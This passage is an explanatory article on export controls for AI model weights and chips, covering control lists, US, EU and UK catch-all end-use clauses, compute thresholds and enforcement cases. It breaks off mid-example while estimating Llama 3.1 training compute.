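# Export controls on frontier AI model weights and end-use catch-all clauses

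## How export controls work

Export controls are laws that require companies and people to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from rivals and embargoed states. Since 2025 the United States has also tried to apply them to the most capable AI models, particularly to model weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run and alter the model.

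US officials have used two kinds of export control on AI. A list-based control applies to any item that fits a published technical description, and such an item may need a licence. A catch-all clause applies to items that the list does not otherwise restrict, when the danger lies in the use or the user. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces these rules, created a list entry for the weights of the most heavily trained closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the entry, and formally deleted it in a rule issued on 16 November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied partly on an end-use clause to restrict two models made by Anthropic, and in November 2026 BIS wrote a new end-use control for data centres.

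BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover commercial goods, software and technology that also have military or security uses. Most weapons fall under separate State Department rules.

### Licences and the control list

A licence is BIS's authorisation for a stated export or other regulated activity. Most exports don't need one. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item can be "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it, without requiring a licence. A licence requirement arises from either what the item is or who will use it and for what purpose.

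An exporter classifies an item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category and the letter gives the type of item. The entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, belongs to category 3 (electronics) and group A (hardware). The entry that BIS created for model weights, 4E091, belonged to category 4 (computers) and group E (technology). Each entry also gives a technical description, often with a numerical threshold, and the reasons for the control. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination, because the same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada.

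Any item under BIS's jurisdiction that matches no entry on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. Most consumer goods are EAR99, and exporters can ship them to most of the world without a license. They are still subject to the EAR, so an end-use clause can apply to them.

If the list requires a licence, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, a standing authorisation to export without applying as long as the exporter meets its conditions. Otherwise the exporter applies, and officials review the application under a published policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and case-by-case review has no default.

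The default for reviewing licence applications can matter as much as the list of controlled items. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 AI chip and its equivalents to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence and had to certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of what they shipped for use in the United States. A US laboratory also had to test the chips before export. BIS nonetheless expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default. It kept the presumption of denial for other advanced chips bound for Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia.

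### What counts as an export

BIS regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Sending an item out of the United States, physically or electronically, is an export. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, for example from Germany to Iran. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user within one foreign country. BIS can regulate reexports and in-country transfers because items of US origin stay within its jurisdiction wherever they are.

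Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The release can happen through a conversation or by letting a visitor inspect equipment in a way that reveals the technology. If a firm in California shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, it has exported them to India. If the engineer has a green card, they are not a foreign person under the EAR, so the firm needs no licence to show them the files.

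BIS also claims jurisdiction over some goods that foreigners make abroad, based on either their US contents or how they were made. A foreign product generally comes under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and Cuba. The foreign direct product rule brings foreign-made items under US control because US technology or equipment was used to make them. BIS had written about a dozen versions of this rule by August 2026. Most combine a product test, which covers the item and how it was made, with a second test, which covers its destination, recipient or use.

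Nvidia designs advanced AI chips in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. A chip passes the product test if it meets the description in entry 3A090 and essential equipment in the TSMC plant is itself a product of specified US technology. The destination test for such chips covers the whole world, so a chip that has never been in the United States can need a US licence to be shipped from Taiwan to a third country.

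### Knowledge and red flags

A listed item needs a licence whether or not the exporter suspects anything, but an end-use control usually depends on what the exporter knows. Its scope therefore depends on how knowledge is defined. BIS counts positive knowledge of a fact and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A seller who strongly suspects the truth and decides not to ask can therefore "know" it in law. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed lowering the threshold from "high probability" to "more likely than not" and adding a test of what a reasonable person would have known. The older wording was still in force in August 2026.

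BIS provides separate guidance on how companies should act under this standard. An exporter who sees no red flags may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate. Red flags are circumstances suggesting that an item may go to a forbidden use, user or place. BIS publishes more than two dozen examples, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine installation, or a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. A company that learns of a red flag must inquire, and the sale can go ahead if the answers explain it. Otherwise, the company should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application, because going ahead risks a violation. Telling sales staff not to discuss end uses with customers gives no protection, and enforcement officials usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

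Suppose an Ohio firm builds a computer-controlled milling machine whose accuracy falls just short of the control list's threshold for machine tools. A foreign car maker orders one to cut engine parts. Because the machine is not on the list and the use is harmless, the firm ships it without a licence. Three years later, the car maker agrees to sell the machine to a ballistic missile factory in the same country, and BIS's missile clause applies to that country. The machine's classification still doesn't require a licence, but its user and use have changed. The resale is an in-country transfer of a US-origin item, so the car maker needs a licence from BIS if it knows what the factory produces, even though it is a foreign company selling its own property at home.

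Suppose a missile factory uses a trading company to buy an unlisted machine from a firm in Ohio. If the trading company refuses installation and gives a freight forwarder's address, the Ohio firm has to ask questions. If it has a credible website and a plausible story about tractor parts, the firm sees no red flag and can lawfully ship. Listing the machine would close that gap, because officials would see every application for a destination the listing covered and could check the buyer against intelligence that exporters don't have. But sales to every car maker in those destinations would then have to go through licensing too. End-use controls avoid that burden but miss dangerous sales that nobody recognises in time. The government can reduce that risk by sending a company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for stated exports, whatever the company itself knew.

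### Model weights and remote access

Model weights are files of numbers, so they are much easier to move and copy than physical goods such as a milling machine weighing several tonnes. Developers commonly store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. At 8 bits, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent abroad in under 15 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Copying a model costs almost nothing, even though training it may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The owner still has the original after a theft, so the theft may go unnoticed. In January 2025, BIS added a red flag for companies that rent out computing power. The agency warned that helping certain foreign customers to train a model covered by the new entry created a substantial risk of unlicensed export of the weights "due to their digital nature".

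Most people who use a frontier model never receive its weights. They send requests over a network, often through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return only the output. This remote access lets the developer log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. When the Commerce Department issued its order in June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer cannot disable a copy of the weights that somebody else has made, and whoever holds that copy can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

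A company that cannot lawfully import advanced chips may be able to rent time on the same chips in a data centre elsewhere and train its own model there remotely. For years BIS took the view that remote use was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The June 2026 order departed from that view.

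Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, generally fall outside these controls. BIS excludes published technology and software from its jurisdiction, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms. Posting a file on a public website without restrictions counts as publication.

### Measuring chips

For chips, BIS needs a measure of capability that an exporter can calculate from a data sheet. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines in a technical note to entry 3A090:

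TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, summed over all its processing units. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. This makes two arithmetic operations (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*), which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip processes.

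Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. For a group of chips, application instructions reprinted by CustomsMobile, a trade regulation website, require exporters to add the chips' scores. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 15.8 million.

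TPP measures only arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. The two chips therefore have the same TPP, even though the H200 is better at running trained models, which is usually limited by memory. BIS accounted for this in its January 2026 policy by setting a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP ceiling of 21,000. Per-chip ceilings also don't limit how many chips a buyer can connect, and IFP argues that a whole cluster's performance per dollar matters more than the power of any single chip.

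### The four multilateral regimes

A US licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent item from another country, so governments coordinate their control lists through four multilateral regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and the equipment for making them, the Australia Group covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items.

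Each regime sets common control lists but does not issue licences or punish exporters. Members write the lists into national law and decide on licence applications themselves. The United States, for instance, divides the missile regime's list between BIS and the State Department. Members need not be allies. BIS counts 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including China and Russia.

Governments can also bring their national control lists closer together by acting individually. Japan added advanced chip-making equipment, including certain lithography machines, to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added the same equipment in September 2024. BIS takes such controls into account. It claims jurisdiction over one type of foreign-made chip-making equipment destined for advanced chip production if the equipment contains any amount of controlled US content, but it does not apply this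 special rule when the country that first exported the equipment already controls it.

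## End-use and end-user clauses before 2025

A control list covers only the items its drafters anticipated. In the 1980s Iraq equipped its weapons programmes partly with unlisted goods. West German firms sold it plants described in the contracts as pesticide factories, which Iraq used to make chemical weapons. Its secret nuclear programme used electromagnetic isotope separation, in which large magnets sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had stopped enriching uranium this way in the 1940s, and the nuclear suppliers' lists left out much of the equipment. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War.

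President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990. US rules already required a licence for items that the exporter knew would go into nuclear weapons work. In 1991 the Commerce Department extended this approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, and restricted the help Americans could give such projects. The new provisions became known as catch-all clauses because they applied to every item under the department's jurisdiction, even ordinary ones. An executive order of November 1994 directed the continued regulation of Americans' help with weapons projects, according to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*.

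Other exporting countries followed. Anthony (2003) writes in *Supply-side measures* that multilateral discussions in the 1990s guided governments as they revised their national controls. The European Union included a clause on unlisted items in its first common regulation in 1994. The Australia Group then added a catch-all clause to its guidelines in 2002, followed by the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

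The Wassenaar Arrangement deals with conventional arms, where it is harder to tell a dangerous customer from a normal one. Its members reviewed its work in 2003, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Transfer controls and destruction*, and in the same year they agreed a statement on unlisted dual-use items, which is reproduced in the Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018). Each member agrees to require a licence for unlisted items if the destination is under a United Nations arms embargo, or a regional embargo that the member observes, and if the member's authorities have told the exporter that the items are or may be for a military end use. An exporter who is aware of such a use must report it to the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

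The statement lets each member define "military end use" for itself. The definition it offers as a guide covers only use together with an item on the member's own military list. Members also reserved the right to adopt wider national measures. The clauses written by the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom differ in who has to know what and in who decides.

### The US clauses

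The US clauses are in Part 744 of the EAR. The table summarises the main ones as they stood in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024). "Any item" means any item subject to the EAR.

| Section | Use or user | Items and countries | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear facilities outside international safeguards, and fuel-cycle work such as reprocessing | Any item; all countries except a listed group | Knowledge or notice |
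| 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more; any rocket or drone meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction | Any item; countries of missile concern for the range test, and nearly the whole world for the delivery test | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Any item; worldwide | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.6 | US persons' support for the weapons uses above or for military intelligence | Services, and foreign items outside the EAR; countries vary by use | Knowledge or notice |
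| 744.21 | Military uses and users | Specified items for Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela; any item for Belarus and Russia | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.22 | Military-intelligence uses and users | Any item; Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers, advanced chip production and chip-making equipment | Items vary by use; mainly Macau and Country Group D:5 | Knowledge or notice |
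| 744.11 and 744.16 | Entities named on the Entity List | Items stated in each entry; wherever the entity takes part | The entity's role in the transaction, or notice |

Most of the clauses require a licence if either of two triggers is met. One is the exporter's knowledge, which in US law includes awareness of a high probability. The other is a notice from BIS that an export carries an "unacceptable risk" of use in the forbidden activity, or diversion to it. BIS can send the notice to one company, as an is-informed letter, or publish it for everyone. Under the weapons clauses, an official can give notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. If goods are already on their way when BIS gives notice under most of these clauses, its general provisions for Part 744 bar the exporter from proceeding any further without a licence.

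Some clauses also require a licence when the exporter is unsure of the exact end use. Under section 744.3, a company that knows its valves will go into rockets in a country of missile concern needs a licence even if it cannot find out the rockets' range. Section 744.23 likewise requires a licence for certain chip-making items if the exporter knows that the Chinese plant receiving them makes chips, but not whether those chips are advanced. Because the exporter needs a licence when it lacks this information, both rules give it a reason to ask.

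**Military use.** Armies buy food, vehicles and office software as well as weapons, and BIS drew its military clause more narrowly than the weapons clauses. In 2007 it introduced a version for China that covered a short list of items and applied based only on their end use. BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) widened the controls on China, Russia and Venezuela from June 2020. Exporters to China then also had to consider whether the customer was a military end user, even if the order was for a civilian purpose.

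The later text, in BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* (2024), covers any item subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but for China and four other countries it covers only the items in a supplement, mostly listed goods of modest capability that would not otherwise need a licence. Its definitions, however, are broad. A military end use includes anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, maintenance, development or production of military items, and a military end user can be a commercial company if its activities are meant to support such uses. BIS publishes a list of military end users, which began in December 2020 with 58 Chinese and 45 Russian companies. Under the regulation this list is not exhaustive, so exporters must judge every other customer in these countries for themselves.

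**Military intelligence.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control, among other things, US persons' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added section 744.22. The clause covers fewer users than the military clause but far more items. According to BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025), an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item is meant, "entirely or in part", for a military-intelligence end use or end user in the countries covered.

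A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. The regulation lists examples, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining military items that support such an organisation, or incorporating something into those items. This is narrower than the phrase suggests, since analysing intercepted messages on an ordinary computer would not obviously qualify. Selling that computer to the GRU would still be covered, because the GRU is a military-intelligence end user.

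BIS can also impose the licence requirement by notice, for any item, if it finds an unacceptable risk of use in or diversion to military intelligence, even if the exporter knows nothing about that risk. Unlike the weapons clauses, the notice paragraph in § 744.22 does not specify which official must give an individual notice or how soon written notice must follow an oral one. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, and the only licence exception covers certain US government business. The Commerce Department used this end-use clause for two AI models in June 2026.

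**US persons.** Americans can help a weapons programme without exporting anything from the United States. Section 744.6 therefore applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, to US companies and to anyone in the United States. They need a licence to "support" the weapons uses or military intelligence. Support includes moving foreign goods that BIS could not otherwise regulate, and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist or benefit the end use. For example, a US engineer who takes a job at a missile factory in a country of concern needs a licence even if every part there is foreign.

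In October 2022 BIS turned the notice power in this section, which was written for individual cases, into a general rule. It told all US persons that they needed licences to ship or service items for advanced chip production in China. In 2023 it extended the requirement to Macau and then to the other D:5 countries. For certain chip-making machines, the requirement applied regardless of the end use or end user, so it worked much like a control list.

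BIS added § 744.23 in the same month. Its supercomputer clause covers specified chips and computers when the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. The EAR defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. The chip production clause covers any item subject to the EAR, including ordinary tools, if the exporter knows it will be used to make chips at a plant that produces advanced ones. A third clause, on advanced computing items, depends on where the customer has its headquarters. It covers a Chinese cloud company's data centres in many countries outside China, whatever the company plans to do there.

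BIS names organisations on the Entity List, so exporters do not have to judge for themselves whether those organisations are dangerous. An interagency committee, with members from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, generally makes the listing decisions. To add an entity, it needs reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that the entity is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how officials will review applications. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR. The licence requirement applies when a listed entity is a buyer, intermediary or end user, regardless of what the exporter knows about how the items will be used.

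Before 2025, a listing did not automatically extend to a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS could respond to a front company by adding it to the list or by sending an exporter a notice. BIS can send such a notice if it sees an unacceptable risk that a customer is acting as an agent, front or shell company for a listed entity.

### The European and British clauses

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* applies directly in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences and punish violations. Article 4, the general catch-all clause, covers unlisted dual-use items that are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in illegally exported military goods.

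The licence requirement normally begins when the authority informs the exporter. An exporter who is aware of a forbidden use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. In the US, by contrast, the exporter's knowledge triggers the requirement automatically. Awareness is also a higher standard than "knowledge" under US rules. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on the cyber-surveillance clause, it means positive knowledge, so the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. Member states can set a lower threshold by requiring a licence whenever an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use.

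Article 4's military clause is narrower than the American one in two other ways. It covers only items that will go into military goods, equipment for developing, producing or maintaining them, and unfinished products for use in a plant that makes them. It does not cover unlisted software that an army buys for its staff officers. The clause also depends on an arms embargo, which the regulation defines as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or by the UN Security Council. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration by European leaders in June 1989, so it is doubtful whether the clause covers China.

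Articles 5, 9 and 10 have other purposes:

- **Article 5** covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. It has the same sequence of notice, awareness and optional suspicion as Article 4, but it applies to any destination. If all member states agree that a type of transaction needs a licence, the Commission publishes the details.
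- **Article 9** allows a member state to ban or license exports of unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. It can do this with a national control list, and no exporter needs to know anything about the use. The Dutch controls on chip-making machines rest on this article.
- **Article 10** allows other member states to make use of such a list. An exporter elsewhere in the EU needs a licence for an item on it if its own authority informs the exporter that the item may be for a use of concern.

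Britain kept the EU's framework when it left, but in December 2021 ministers announced that they would strengthen the military end-use control and add China to the destinations it covers, according to HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2021*. The new control took effect in May 2022. It applies to unlisted items for use by the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed destination, or by anyone acting for them, so it would now cover the staff officers' software. To limit the effect on ordinary trade, ministers exempted medical supplies, food, clothing and other consumer goods, and exporters need a licence only when the government informs them.

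The British rule is stricter for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter with grounds for suspicion needs a licence unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that the items will not be used for such weapons. This exception reduces the risk that the lower threshold poses to honest companies, but it does not protect those that choose not to investigate.

### How the clauses performed

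Authorities can count the licences they refuse but not the shipments of unlisted items that reached a weapons programme undetected, which are the failures that matter most. Evidence on how well the clauses work therefore comes mainly from how governments chose to apply them and from the violations they detected.

The 27 EU member states differed on whether to adopt the suspicion test in Article 4, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022). Seven had adopted it (Austria, Croatia, Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Luxembourg and the Netherlands), and Belgium had it only in Flanders and Wallonia. The other 19, including Germany, France and Italy, had not. A Dutch machine maker with suspicions about a customer therefore needed a licence, while a German competitor with the same suspicions did not need one under this provision. Fourteen states applied a suspicion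 test to brokers, who arrange sales between foreign countries. In six of those, the broker only had to notify the authority, which then decided whether to require a licence.

According to Bromley and Brockmann's *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation* (2021), industry associations complained that member states also interpreted the common parts of the clauses differently. In 2016, the European Commission proposed that a catch-all decision in one member state should apply across the Union, with a right for other states to object. The Council, which represents the member states, opposed this, and the final regulation left it out. The maximum prison term for a violation also varied, from 30 years in France to three in Slovakia.

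Governments kept these decisions national because, as Bromley and Brockmann explain, member states make different goods and have different ties with the countries that buy them, so they judge the same sale differently. The 2021 regulation is meant to reduce these differences by having authorities share information. They must normally tell one another when they impose a catch-all requirement, and they must take account of each other's refusals. Enforcement agencies also gained a formal place in the EU group that oversees the rules. These measures make it harder for a buyer refused in one member state to place the same order in another, but they don't oblige the second state to refuse.

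In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in a US criminal case to selling computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and was fined $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 over sales to a second Russian nuclear laboratory. Both laboratories already had the computers when the companies were prosecuted. The nuclear clause was written for sales like these, in which a general-purpose computer becomes a problem because of who buys it.

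Later cases involved buyers that BIS had already named. Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to it for years, using another institution's name as an alias, and some of the subsidiary's employees knew who the customer was. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to Huawei, which was also on the Entity List. Seagate knew the buyer was Huawei but believed that its foreign-made drives were outside the foreign direct product rule. Its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei.

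The most common objection to end-use controls is that a buyer can hide. At Cadence, a listed buyer evaded the Entity List by using an alias for as long as the people who recognised the alias kept quiet. BIS responds mainly by sending officials to visit foreign customers before or after a shipment. If they cannot verify a customer, they can put it on the Unverified List. Before shipping an item to that customer without a licence, an exporter must obtain a signed statement of the end use and a promise to cooperate with inspections. Foreign governments can block the visits, but BIS may treat sustained obstruction as grounds for adding an entity to the Entity List, even if the entity itself did nothing wrong.

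Exporters also object that the wording is vague. They cannot easily tell in advance what "may assist or benefit" a missile programme, or when a commercial supplier to an army becomes a military end user. Defenders usually reply that buyers could arrange their purchases around precise wording, as they can around a list. BIS reduces the uncertainty by naming some military end users and giving advisory opinions on individual chip plants. In the EU, the exporter reports what it is aware of and the authority decides. This is easier for the exporter, but a government will not act if it receives no report and has no intelligence of its own.

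Every seller bears the cost of compliance, including those with harmless customers. The Wassenaar Arrangement publishes 35 questions for companies to ask about an order, such as whether the product seems too capable for the stated purpose, whether the customer is paying unusually well and whether the installation site is under strict security. A large manufacturer can employ people to do this, but a small one may turn away legitimate business or risk selling without adequate checks. For goods with many civilian buyers and few dangerous ones, end-use screening is still probably cheaper than adding the goods to a control list.

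In July 2024 BIS proposed to revise its military and military-intelligence controls and to add a category of "military-support end users". This would have extended the controls to more customers, but exporters would have had to make more of the judgements they already found difficult.

### Unlisted software and model weights

The EAR defines an item to include software and technology as well as physical goods, so most US end-use clauses apply to files. Before January 2025, no entry on the Commerce Control List specifically described model weights. A US developer could generally send unpublished weights to a foreign customer without a licence. But if the developer knew that the customer would use them to design a nerve agent, section 744.4 would have required a licence for any destination.

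Whether exports to military customers needed a licence depended on the country. For China, § 744.21 covers only the items in its supplement, which do not include files classified as EAR99. A developer could therefore have sent EAR99 weights to a Chinese army logistics office without a licence under § 744.21, if the office was not on the Entity List. Sending the same file to the Russian army would have required a licence. So would sending it to Chinese military intelligence, because § 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR.

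None of these clauses covers open-weight models, because BIS generally does not regulate published files. It is less clear whether they cover remote access. BIS has long held that a customer who only sends questions to a model receives no item, so clauses about exporting items do not apply. But § 744.6 covers services. A US company that knowingly ran a model for a foreign missile programme in a country of concern, or for Chinese military intelligence, would be performing a service that may assist the end user. BIS applied this reasoning to training AI models in guidance issued in May 2025.

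EU law covers files in a similar way. Its dual-use regulation includes software and technology among dual-use items, and it counts sending them electronically to a destination outside the EU, or making them available electronically to people there, as an export. Unlisted weights with both civil and military uses could therefore fall under Article 4 once an authority informed the developer of a forbidden use. Article 5 is a poor fit because it covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance. A member state that wanted to control weights in general could put them on a national list under Article 9.

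The regulation is less explicit about published weights than the US rules are. Its exemption for technical assistance expressly includes information in the public domain, and the notes to the EU control list have a similar exemption for listed items, but Article 4 has no such wording. Bromley and Brockmann found that member states disagreed on whether and how the location of a cloud server matters. The Commission proposed clarifying that uploading controlled software to a cloud needs no licence, but member states could not agree, and the definition of export did not change.

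Weights also make the knowledge test harder to apply. The US clauses generally depend on what the exporter knows at the time of export. A buyer of a milling machine usually plans to make a particular part, and an inspector can later check that the machine is still on the factory floor. A general-purpose model can both write advertising copy and help design a missile. If the customer passes on a copy, the transfer may need its own licence, but the original file stays in place, so finding it there does not show an inspector whether the customer has shared a copy.

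## How training compute became a legal trigger, 2018–2024

End-use clauses mostly leave it to exporters to recognise a dangerous sale of unlisted software. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress asked the executive branch to find new technologies to add to the control list itself. *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the president to run a continuing interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by the main control lists. The Commerce Department must then control their export, at a minimum by requiring licences for countries under a US embargo, and the State Department must propose them to the multilateral regimes.

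Congress did not define "emerging". In November 2018 BIS asked the public how to identify emerging technologies and listed 14 categories to consider, according to the law firm White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control*. AI was one of them, but a control on all AI would have caught translation apps and spam filters, so BIS needed a way to describe only the dangerous systems.

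### Listing AI by function

In January 2020 BIS tried defining controlled software by what it does. It listed programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition model, to analyse satellite and aerial images. Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) reproduces the definition, which covered only programs with all the features BIS named. A program had to provide a graphical interface in which the user marks objects such as vehicles or houses, adjust the marked examples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and find matching objects in new images.

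Exporters needed a licence to send this geospatial AI software anywhere except Canada. BIS listed it under ECCN 0D521, part of a temporary series, and later extended the control to January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). Lawyers disagreed about whether the rule came from the 2018 mandate. White & Case called it the first emerging-technology control, while Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) found no direct link to the mandate.

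The definition was precise enough that a software company could check its product against it, and almost every other AI developer could ignore it. Software could also easily fall outside the definition, which excluded any program that lacked a graphical interface or trained a different kind of network. Before the end of 2020, Google researchers had shown that transformers, the architecture behind language models, could recognise images about as well as convolutional networks. General-purpose models posed a bigger problem for controls based on function, because they have no single function to list.

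BIS then turned to hardware, and in October 2022 it controlled chips that combined high processing power with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, which had slower connections but kept most of the processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and processing power per unit of chip area. These rules gave officials and companies a numerical definition of advanced AI hardware. But TPP measures a chip's speed, while a threshold for models has to count all the operations in a training run.

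### The 10^26 threshold

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in tests designed to elicit dangerous behaviour. The order did not require them to get permission to train, release or export a model.

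The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second at a single site, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The Commerce Department could replace all these provisional numbers.

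The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Three months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had offered the figure as an example and estimated that this much compute would cost about $100 million or more. The paper proposed exempting models below the threshold from regulation on the grounds that they had no reasonable probability of being dangerous. The exemption would also let small companies and academics know that the rules did not apply to them. The paper's claim about models below the threshold is weaker than a claim that models above it are dangerous.

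The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities and record how those customers paid. Until the department set its own criteria, a model would be covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a single-site cluster of the size described above.

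The department published its proposal in January 2024 but had not finalised it by the end of the year. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter article, observes that checking every data-centre customer would be very burdensome. A compute threshold narrows the checks to a few customers. The order's single-site condition left an obvious gap, since a customer could spread one training run over several data centres.

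President Trump revoked the order early in his second term, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). By then BIS had put the same compute threshold into its January 2025 control on model weights.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training data can estimate training compute:

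C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer performs one multiply-accumulate step per parameter, which counts as two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and if the developer goes through the data twice, every token counts twice.

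Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

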